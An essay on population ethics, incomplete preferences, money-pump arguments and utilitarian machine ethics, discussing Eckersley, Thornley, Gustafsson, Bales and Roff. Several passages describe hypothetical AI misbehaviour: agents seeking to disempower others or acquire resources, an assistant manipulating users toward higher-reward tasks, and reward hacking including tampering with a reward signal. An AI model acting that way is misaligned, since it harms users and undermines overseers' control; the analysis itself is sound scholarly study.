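In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called ranking Z above A because Z has the larger total an instance of the repugnant conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö, 2021) quotes the conclusion as the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows from comparing totals, in the same way as the result about headaches. Ten billion people at level 100 have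 a total of 1,000 billion, and more than 1,000 billion people at level 1 have a larger total.

Refusing to add up benefits is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit also found an argument that leads to it without starting from a sum.

1. Going from A to A+ adds ten billion people whose lives are well worth living and harms nobody. So A+ is not worse than A.
2. B has as many people as A+. It is perfectly equal, and its average is higher. So B is better than A+.
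3. If "not worse" means "at least as good", B is better than A by transitivity.
4. Repeat the steps. Each round adds as many people as already exist, at 40% of their level, and then levels everyone at 75% of the old level. After 16 rounds the level has fallen from 100 to about 1, and the population has grown to about 655 trillion.

Ranking populations by their average rules out the first step, since adding the extra people lowers the average from 100 to 70. But suppose we start with population A and must add either the ten billion people at 40 or one billion people in torment at −100. Adding the tormented people lowers the average only to 900 ÷ 11, or about 82, so by this ranking it is better to create a billion tormented lives than ten billion good ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this a sadistic conclusion. Ranking by the average also places one person at 101 above ten billion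 at 100.

### Four conditions that conflict

Arrhenius showed that better formulas won't remove the problem. The simplest of his theorems in Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, has four conditions, all of which compare populations with other things equal:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high well-being is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive well-being.
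- Inequality aversion: take any three levels, high, middle and low, and any group at the high level. Some larger group at the low level is such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone who exists better off and adding people with positive well-being does not make things worse.

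No transitive ranking satisfies all four, if "not worse" again means "at least as good". Let H be a population of the sort that Quality describes, say ten billion people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a large number of people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good as H. By inequality aversion, if we add enough people, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that result. (If we go by the total, adding 990 billion is enough.) By egalitarian dominance, putting everyone at 3 is better still. So a huge population at 3 is better than H. But 3 is a very low level, so by Quality, H is at least as good as that population, which is a contradiction.

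People who accept the theorem disagree about what to give up. Some reject Quality and accept the repugnant conclusion, as the philosopher Michael Huemer did in 2008. Defenders of this reply say that lives barely worth living are still worth living, and that nobody can really picture hundreds of trillions of people. Others count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level, say 10. Z then scores far below A. But adding a billion people at 5 scores −5 billion, while adding ten million people at −100 scores only −1.1 billion, so the sadistic conclusion returns. Broome makes the level vague, so that adding people whose welfare falls within a certain range makes a population neither definitely better nor definitely worse. Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity, and Tomlin reports that a case of adding people first led Temkin to do so.

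The 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues has 29 authors, who agree that an adequate theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. They disagree about whether the conclusion is true. Some accept it, some think it matters little, and some doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement doesn't show that Z is better than A, but the theorem supports their advice about method. Every transitive ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so rejecting every theory that violates one would leave none. One may still reject the total view because of Z, if the alternatives have less objectionable implications.

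### Should a machine have a single objective?

Eckersley concludes from these theorems that engineers should give high-stakes systems uncertain objectives. Weapons, systems that assess the risk of reoffending and software that allocates medical care already make or guide decisions about how long and how well people live. A system that maximizes one objective function has a complete ranking of outcomes, and every such ranking violates some condition that people strongly believe. Learning the function from human feedback does not help, because the result is still a complete ranking. Since people don't agree about which condition to drop, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into a machine.

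Eckersley considers two forms of uncertainty. The first is an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave open at least two of the comparisons the conditions require. In the proof above, if only the comparison between H and the population at 3 were open, the other three steps would settle it. The second form assigns a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. With n conditions in the circle, the bound is 1/n.

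Both results are correct, but the recommendation does not follow from them. The contradiction requires only transitivity, so an incomplete ranking cannot satisfy all four conditions either. It leaves some required comparisons open instead of contradicting them. Whether that is an improvement is a moral question, and the theorem has no bearing on it. The machine also still has to act. If it can bring about only H or the larger population, one of them will exist even if its ranking does not compare them, and waiting for instructions has consequences too. Eckersley admits that rules for acting on uncertain rankings will sometimes violate the conditions, at least by inaction.

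Probabilities may not remove the single objective. If a machine gives equal probability to the total and the average and maximizes the expected value, it is maximizing a new function, half the total plus half the average, which ranks all outcomes as completely as either does alone. The new ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. With totals in billions, A scores (1,000 + 100) ÷ 2 = 550 and Z scores (2,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1,000.5, but with totals in trillions, A scores 50.5 and Z scores 1.5. Eckersley criticizes fixed exchange rates between totals and averages for much the same reason. To get what Eckersley wants, a designer also has to change the decision rule, for instance by having the machine act only when one option is more likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise ask a person.

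That is sensible advice for contested decisions, but the case for it comes from ordinary moral disagreement and does not depend on Arrhenius's theorem. The theorem concerns comparisons between populations of very different sizes. A program that allocates kidneys among existing patients will rarely have to make such comparisons, though one that allocates fertility treatment might. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already arise in small decisions. He may be right, but showing this requires separate arguments, such as those about headaches and lifeboats.

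Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. The second is more doubtful, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for most objectives, so an agent uncertain between several objectives has a reason to acquire all three.

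## The view that rational agents need not rank everything on one scale

Eckersley's suggestion that a machine should leave some outcomes unranked conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, whose completeness axiom requires an agent to rank every pair of outcomes. But many theorists doubt that rationality requires completeness. The economist Robert Aumann, who developed a version of utility theory without it in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). Other critics of the standard theory think that a sensible person's choices may depend on what other options are available, or may give extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

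Defenders of the axioms reply that anyone who breaks them can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this reply works and whether it helps predict how advanced AI will behave.

### Two careers and a small raise

Someone who is indifferent between two £20 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. Now suppose you must choose between a career in the army and a career as a priest, and after thinking hard you prefer neither. The army then offers you a slightly higher salary. You certainly prefer the better-paid army career to the ordinary one, so if you had been indifferent between the ordinary army career and the priesthood, transitivity would require you to prefer the better-paid army career to the priesthood too. But many people in this position would be as torn as before the raise, so they were not indifferent.

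This is the small-improvement argument, and the two careers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility. Someone who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them has a "preferential gap", which violates completeness. Defining indifference as having no preference either way would preserve completeness but violate transitivity. You would be indifferent between the army and the priesthood, and between the priesthood and the better-paid army career, but you would still prefer the better-paid army career to the ordinary one.

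Epistemicists think that one career is better for you, or that the two are exactly equal, but you can't tell which. On this view you are uncertain about values, and expected utility theory can stay as it is. But if you maximize expected utility, you will prefer one career unless their expected utilities are exactly equal, and in that case the raise will break the tie. An epistemicist who keeps expected utility theory must therefore say that someone who is still torn after the raise has made a mistake. Other philosophers, including Broome, think it is vague which career is better, and still others think the two can't be compared at all.

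The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks options like these can be compared, but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. One version of her account considers every reasonable assessment of the difference in value between two options. If all the assessments are positive, the first option is better; if all are negative, it is worse; and if all are zero, the two are equal. If there are no assessments, the options are incomparable. In any other case they are on a par.

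For example, suppose that reasonable people could judge the army career to be from 3 units worse than the priesthood to 3 units better. If every assessment values the raise at half a unit, the range becomes 2.5 units worse to 3.5 units better, and the careers are still on a par. A raise worth 4 units would make the range 1 to 7 units better, so the army career would be better. This explains why a small raise may leave you torn but a very large one would not.

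An agent with gaps in her preferences can still choose in an orderly way. Her preferences correspond to a set of utility functions instead of just one, like a committee whose members each have a complete ranking. She prefers one option to another only if every member does. Aumann suggested that she may choose any option as long as she prefers no other to it. A stricter rule permits only options that some member ranks top. Suppose one member ranks A above B above C, and the other ranks C above B above A. Aumann's rule permits all three, because no option beats another in both rankings. The stricter rule forbids B, because neither member ranks it top. Neither rule lets her take the ordinary army career when the better-paid one is on offer.

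People's choices may violate more than one axiom of the standard theory at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. Most alternative theories drop either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. Theorists have shown that a model without either axiom is coherent, but nobody has yet tested one on data.

### Choices that depend on the menu

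If you choose by a single ranking, adding an option you don't take shouldn't change your choice between the others. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen gave examples of choices that break this rule. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit bowl, but would take it if there were a second one. Adding the second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, even though she doesn't take the second. No fixed ranking of the two apples and nothing can explain both choices.

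In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you are inclined to accept. If he also offers you cocaine, you go home. This example is easier to reconcile with the standard theory, because you learn something about him from the offer. You now expect a different sort of afternoon, and expected utility theory allows you to change your mind about tea when your expectations change.

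The guest learns nothing from the second apple that would make her want an apple more. The usual reply is that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, because taking the last one is rude. To stop this reply from excusing every inconsistency, Gustafsson (2022) proposes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

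Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, she goes mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. These choices seem to form a cycle. If we distinguish between staying at home with and without cowardice, however, they fit a ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. He thinks it is rational to care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was an option.

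That resolves the cycle, and the same reasoning applies to the apples. But anyone who accepts this reasoning also grants much of what Sen wanted to show, because somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about, and that judgment can't be derived from the axioms.

Sen had made a broader complaint in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Economists often use one preference ordering to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest and what she thinks ought to happen. According to Sen, a person who had only one ordering for all three would be a "rational fool". He distinguished sympathy, in which other people's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, in which you act against a wrong that does not affect your own welfare.

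In his illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. Boy A invites boy B to choose, and is annoyed when B takes the large apple. B asks which one A would have chosen. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got it. B's reply is good if A would have chosen the small apple because he enjoyed seeing B eat the large one, but it misses the point if A would have chosen it out of politeness, even though it left him worse off.

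Sen's complaint is compatible with all four axioms, since they don't require preferences to be selfish. But an economist who judges a policy by adding up people's utilities counts the polite boy's sacrifices as benefits to him.

### Giving more weight to the worst results

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices as a challenge to the independence axiom. In each lottery below, you draw one of 100 tickets.

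| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Eleven tickets | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Ten tickets | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer Certain to Risky, and Ten tickets to Eleven tickets. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. The two choices differ only in the prize for tickets 12–100. Within each choice, that prize is the same for both lotteries, so under independence it should not affect which lottery you prefer.

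The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks these preferences can be rational. In her theory, an agent has a utility function and also a risk function r, which determines how much weight she gives to the better results. For results with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the second and third results. The agent starts from the worst result and adds each improvement, weighted according to her chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Now let r(p) = p², the same function as in the cautious ranking of societies that McCarthy and colleagues describe, and let the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Certain scores 1 and Risky scores 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. Ten tickets scores 0.02 and Eleven tickets 0.0121. These are the preferences Allais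 described.

Her theory can also separate two motives that expected utility theory does not distinguish. Two people each prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both with a utility function on which the second cup adds less than the first, which misdescribes the second person.

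Explaining all caution in this way also has strange results when the stakes rise. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximizer would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. An agent who follows Buchak's rule, values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² also rejects the small bet, but accepts the large one if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

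Defenders of expected utility theory can again redescribe the outcomes. They can say that drawing ticket 1 in Risky means getting nothing and regretting a lost million, which is worse than getting nothing without regret. This may be true of many people, but it doesn't apply to someone who feels no regret and simply wants a guaranteed minimum.

### Gaps in the values that AI systems learn

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers usually treat these values as preferences and represent them with a utility function or a reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this practice leaves out too much. One of their examples is a person who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have a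 preferential gap between the two, neither preferring one nor valuing them equally. A utility function must rank one above the other or give them equal utility, and a system that maximized it might steer her towards one before she had formed a preference.

Gaps in people's preferences may already be lost when they supply the training data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers to produce this data generally have to pick one and cannot call the two incomparable. It adds that a fully rational person forced to choose can look less than rational.

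A common model of human choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose you choose a better-paid army career over an ordinary one 95% of the time, and pick at random between the ordinary one and the priesthood. The model gives the priesthood the same utility as the ordinary army career, so it predicts that you will choose the better-paid one over the priesthood 95% of the time. If you have a gap between the army and the priesthood, and still pick at random when the army career is the better-paid one, no utilities fit all three results, and the model has to treat some of your choices as errors.

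Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see gaps in preferences as a way to make powerful systems behave more like tools. An assistant that earns 10 points for a good summary and 4 for a good answer to a legal question, and maximizes its total over time, has a reason to persuade people to ask for summaries. To remove this incentive, the designers could give it preferences that are complete only locally. It would rank two histories if users made the same requests at the same times in both, and leave all other pairs unranked. Then it would try to do each task well without preferring one task to another.

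An assistant with no preference for manipulating users may still manipulate them unless it prefers not to. Under Aumann's rule, if it has a gap between two histories, it may choose either, including the one in which it talks a user into a different request. The designers would also need a rule for choosing between options when there is a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into systems at scale, and they do not claim that incompleteness is the only way to make AI safe.

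Their main conclusion is that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these norms. The argument from gaps supports only part of this conclusion. It counts against using a single utility function, but a set of utility functions could represent gaps while still describing only preferences. To get beyond preferences, they also rely on the claim that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which can't be inferred from preferences alone.

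### Paying for what you could have kept

All of these proposals permit preferences that break the axioms, so their supporters need an answer to the money pump. Gustafsson illustrates the basic version with a dean in 1955 who can offer a new recruit three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. The recruit prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 matters more than rank. He will therefore pay the dean a $20 bribe to switch from full to assistant, another to switch to associate and a third to switch back to full.

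A recruit who foresees the offers can escape the scheme. He knows he would pay to go from associate back to full professor, so he stops at assistant, which he prefers to his original contract. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the scheme. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving him a full professor. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate post for free, and if he refuses that, the assistant post, also for free. If he refuses all three offers, he remains a full professor and pays nothing.

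The recruit reasons backwards. He would accept the assistant post if he were offered it, so refusing the associate post would leave him with the assistant post. Knowing this, he would accept the associate post. His first choice is therefore between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and he pays. Foresight no longer protects him, because he knows he would not keep refusing the dean's offers.

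A similar scheme works against people with Allais's preferences. A coin toss will decide whether you get Eleven tickets or Risky. After the toss, a trader will offer to swap Eleven tickets for Ten tickets, or Risky for Certain, for $2. You would accept either swap. But a coin toss between Ten tickets and Certain gives you a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, which are the same chances you already had. So before the toss you expect to pay $2 for no improvement, and you would rather pay the trader $1 now to go away. You could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

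The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences uses the two careers, with A+ as the better-paid army career, A as the ordinary one and B as the priesthood. You start with A+. Someone offers you B for A+, and since you don't prefer A+ to B, you may accept. He then offers you A for B, and since you don't prefer B to A, you may accept again. You have traded A+ for A, the same career with less pay.

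This is weaker than the dean's scheme, because your preferences permit each trade without requiring it. You could also refuse the second offer and become a priest, which you don't regard as a loss. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor way to exploit anyone, and designs a money pump that is supposed to be inescapable. You have an offer of the ordinary army career, and a trader makes you four offers in turn. Accepting any of them ends the bargaining.

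| Offer | What you get if you accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | The army career, minus $1 |
| 2 | The army career, minus $2 |
| 3 | The priesthood |
| 4 | The priesthood, minus $1 |
| None | The army career |

Suppose a dollar or two is too little to make you prefer one career to the other. If you reached offer 4, you might accept or refuse it. So refusing offer 3 risks leaving you with the priesthood minus $1, and can't lead to anything you prefer to the priesthood. As a precaution, you should accept offer 3. At offer 2, you are therefore choosing between the army minus $2 and the priesthood, and might take either. So refusing offer 1 risks leaving you with the army minus $2, and can't lead to anything you prefer to the army minus $1. You should therefore accept offer 1 and pay a dollar for a career you already had.

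### Refusing what is worse than an earlier offer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent with gaps can protect herself by never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Someone who has given up A+ for B will then refuse A. In the longer pump, she can safely refuse offer 1, because she won't then accept offer 2, which is worse. Likewise, if she refuses offer 3, she won't accept offer 4. She ends up with the army career or the priesthood, and pays nothing.

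This policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which offers are coming and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, she would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than X. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left her with Z, which she ranked below Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so she would not have turned down X.

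Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which an agent sticks to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He accepts that his pump would fail if rational agents had to do this, but he thinks they don't have to. Suppose you have given up A+ and are now choosing between A and B, with no preference between them. A+ is gone whatever you do, so he regards it as a sunk cost and sees nothing irrational about taking A.

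This applies a principle he calls decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options no longer available. The money pump against Allais's preferences also depends on this principle, because without it a resolute person could avoid the pump by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan.

Someone can accept separability and still follow Thornley's policy. When she has to choose between A and B, separability permits both, and she takes B. Gustafsson argues that it is still irrational for her to trade A+ for B when an offer of A will follow, even if she is certain that she will refuse A and so seems to need no precaution. The argument is that giving up A+ for B and then B for A would be an irrational series of choices, so at least one choice in it must be irrational. Separability permits the second choice,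 so the irrational one must be the first. And whether the first choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards.

This conclusion is surprising, because it rules out a trade that she knows will lose her nothing. Gustafsson admits that it may seem puzzling, but answers that his premises don't refer to what she expects to do. The conclusion could equally be taken as evidence that a premise is false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take it that way, and think that Thornley's reply, which Petersen developed into a formal rule of choice in 2023, gives reason to doubt separability itself. The policy does have a drawback, which is that after giving up A+ for B, she behaves as if she preferred B to A, although she doesn't. Someone with the same preferences and a different history might take A. Anyone who thinks choices should depend only on preferences and present options will find this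 odd, but she loses no money by it.

Gustafsson and Thornley also defend different kinds of claims. Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, so he needs separability, his other principles about rational choice, and the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force you into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Thornley asks whether advanced AI will have complete preferences and takes no position on whether rational agents must have them, so he needs only the possibility that such a system will follow his policy. If it does, nobody can money-pump it, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

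If the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences fails, some of the other axioms lose support too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence all depend on completeness. His arguments against cyclic preferences like the recruit's, and against Allais's preferences, don't depend on it.

### Whether any theorem makes agents maximize

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility, or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, you will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs,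 not preferences. The complete class theorem in statistics is about avoiding strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Critics answered that he was using "theorem" too narrowly, and one offered a small theorem of the kind he seemed to rule out. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between situations, positive if it would pay to switch and negative if it would have to be paid. If it would pay to go from x to y, and from y to z, then it must demand payment to go from z back to x. Otherwise a trader could take it through all three switches and make a profit.

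The proof is correct, and Thornley accepts it. But it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. It also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. So the dispute is partly about words, and both sides agree that deriving expected utility maximization from the threat of exploitation requires a separate argument for completeness.

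Some critics think the more important problem is that none of these results shows that an AI system will have goals in the first place. Others think the arguments still apply with some force to agents with incomplete preferences, but even they can imagine how a highly capable system might come to have such preferences. For example, it might learn to imitate people who have them, or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

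### What exploitation would do to advanced AI

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the whole argument that AI systems will maximize expected utility because they will avoid exploitation. The argument needs three premises: that agents who break any of the axioms are exploitable, that AI systems as capable as humans will not be exploitable, and that knowing they maximize expected utility would help us predict what they do. Bales rejects all three.

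Bales argues against the first by pointing to continuity, since no money pump forces a certain loss on agents who violate that axiom. The closest case is an agent who would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. Such an agent pays a fixed price for a vanishingly small benefit, but it still gets something in return. Bales thinks a system that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcomes might well behave this way. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed as a guide to how advanced AI will behave, but he does not argue for this.

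The premise that capable systems will avoid exploitation rests on the idea that developers, competition and AI itself will all push systems to become more competent. Bales notes that some successful institutions are exploitable in theory. Suppose that three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Z | X | Y |
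| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cat | Y | Z | X |

A board's preferences can form a cycle like the recruit's, with one majority preferring X to Y, another preferring Y to Z, and another preferring Z to X. Yet companies facing fierce competition still let their boards decide by majority vote. Presumably either nobody is using these cycles as a money pump against the companies, or voting has advantages that outweigh that danger.

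Bales expects much the same of AI. A system loses nothing by being vulnerable to a scheme that no one tries. Someone who wants its money can use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of these. Making preferences fully coherent also takes computing power and effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as teaching the system about finance. The comparison with company boards is only suggestive, since trading with a machine can be much faster than trading with a board. But it shows that competition need not eliminate every preference that someone could exploit in principle.

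The final premise fails because any behaviour can count as maximizing expected utility. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look cyclic, but if it most wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, each trade gets it what it wants. To make predictions, we need to know what sort of utility function the system is likely to have, which we can't learn from the axioms. We might learn it from how developers train AI systems, or from measurements of the preferences that existing systems show.

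Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push advanced systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximizers, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others could gain by exploiting them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that there is a force in this direction. Such a force would work against cyclic preferences that cost a system money in practice. Whether it would also close preferential gaps depends on how the system chooses across them. If the system follows Thornley's policy, it loses nothing because of its gaps, so training and competition have no losses to correct.

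## The view that utilitarianism suits machines, and the limits of computing it

Developers who build a machine to maximize something still have to decide what it should maximize. Some writers think utilitarianism is the natural choice because it involves adding up numbers and picking the largest total, which computers do well. An essay that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in 2020 describes consequentialism as inherently algorithmic and adds that a future general-purpose AI would plausibly pursue goals, maximize and treat people impartially, as consequentialist theories require. The public also seems to associate machines with utilitarianism. Myers and Everett found this association in four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They also found that people distrust advisors who give utilitarian advice.

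Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write consequentialism as a formula for maximizing expected value. To program it, someone would have to decide how good each outcome would be, how likely it is and how much weight the distant future should get, and they point out that reasonable people can disagree about all three. If a programmer discounts the future by 3% a year, a death in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth as much as a death now.

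### A program that does Bentham's arithmetic

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a program called JEREMY that follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the net pleasure it is likely to produce. JEREMY's user describes each possible action and names the people it would affect. For each person, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, on a five-step scale that the program turns into numbers from 2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program then calculates

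net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × probability,

and recommends the action with the highest total. An earlier version also multiplied each term by how long the feeling would last.

Suppose Ann and Ben can hold a party or go to the cinema, and Cat lives next door. Every feeling lasts one evening, so duration makes no difference.

| | Party | Cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Very pleasant, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | Somewhat pleasant, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
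| Ben | Somewhat pleasant, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Somewhat pleasant, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Cat | Very unpleasant, somewhat likely: −2 × 0.5 = −1 | No effect: 0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.3 |

JEREMY recommends the cinema. But if the programmers had given "very" a value of 3 instead of 2, the party would score 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.4, and JEREMY would recommend it instead. Hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't determine whether a very pleasant evening is worth two somewhat pleasant ones or three. The program also treats Ann's "very" and Cat's "very" as the same size, which is an interpersonal comparison.

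Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version of JEREMY might follow the theory better than a person could, because it would do the arithmetic exactly, be impartial and consider every possible action. But the arithmetic is easier than listing the actions and predicting their effects on everyone, which JEREMY's user has to do. Considering every possible action is very hard for a computer too.

Anderson and colleagues abandoned hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory behind JEREMY, for a moral reason. They wanted a theory that is consistent, gives an answer in every dilemma, is practical and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought this one could meet all but the last requirement, since it would permit killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross's list of duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can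 override. Ross left it to intuition which duty is stronger in a given case, so they tried to have a machine learn this from examples.

The result was MedEthEx, which deals with a single kind of dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept his decision. Training on four of the 18 possible cases was enough for the program to learn a principle that covers the rest. Anderson and colleagues had concluded that fixed weights could not express how the duties interact, so the program learns logical rules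 instead of a weighted sum. MedEthEx is therefore evidence against the idea that only a theory based on adding suits a computer, though it needs experts who agree on the training cases.

JEREMY's user also decides whose feelings count. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tries to define this mathematically for a theory that adds up satisfied preferences instead of pleasures. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose states change at each step by a fixed rule. Any arrangement of cells, s, might be an agent. To find out what s wants, Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis and applies Bayes' theorem, P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s). Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would pick s, and P(u) is higher for simpler functions. The welfare of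 s is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by P(u | s), and the value of a world's history is the total welfare of every arrangement at every time. The equivalent of a rock should add nothing that matters, because the most likely hypothesis is that it is indifferent to everything. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* similarly recommends treating moral standing as a continuous scale instead of dividing beings into those that count and those that don't. Oesterheld does not offer his definition as a way for people to make decisions. The sum may be infinite, and he leaves the problem of interpersonal comparison unsolved.

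### Whether reward works like pleasure

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that many machines already follow a crude utilitarianism, whether or not anyone intended it. Roff thinks a hedonistic act utilitarian reasons the same way as a reinforcement learning system, with pleasure as the reward. If so, the standard objections to utilitarianism should predict how such systems go wrong.

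One problem is side effects. A robot rewarded only for tidying a room quickly may break a vase, because its reward does not depend on the vase. Roff compares this with the complaint that utilitarians violate people's rights in pursuit of the greatest good. Another problem is reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. Roff sees a precedent in Bentham's remark that pushpin, a children's game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The extreme case is a system that tampers with its own reward signal. Nozick imagined something similar in 1974, an "experience machine" that gives its user any pleasant experiences she likes, and he thought a life spent in it would not be worth choosing.

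The comparison is weaker than Roff suggests, because a reinforcement learner maximizes its own reward, whereas a utilitarian maximizes everyone's well-being. Utilitarianism counts the owner's distress about the vase, so a robot that ignores it falls short of utilitarianism. A hedonistic utilitarian who spent her life in the experience machine would give up her chances of helping anyone else, so her theory would normally forbid it. (It is harder to object on hedonistic grounds to plugging everybody in.) One of Roff's own examples of act utilitarian reasoning, a person who jumps a queue because she values her time more highly, is an example of egoism. It is also unclear why reinforcement learning should correspond to act utilitarianism in particular. Card and Smith compare it to rule consequentialism, which recommends the set of rules with the best results, because a learner looks for a good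 policy covering all situations rather than one good act.

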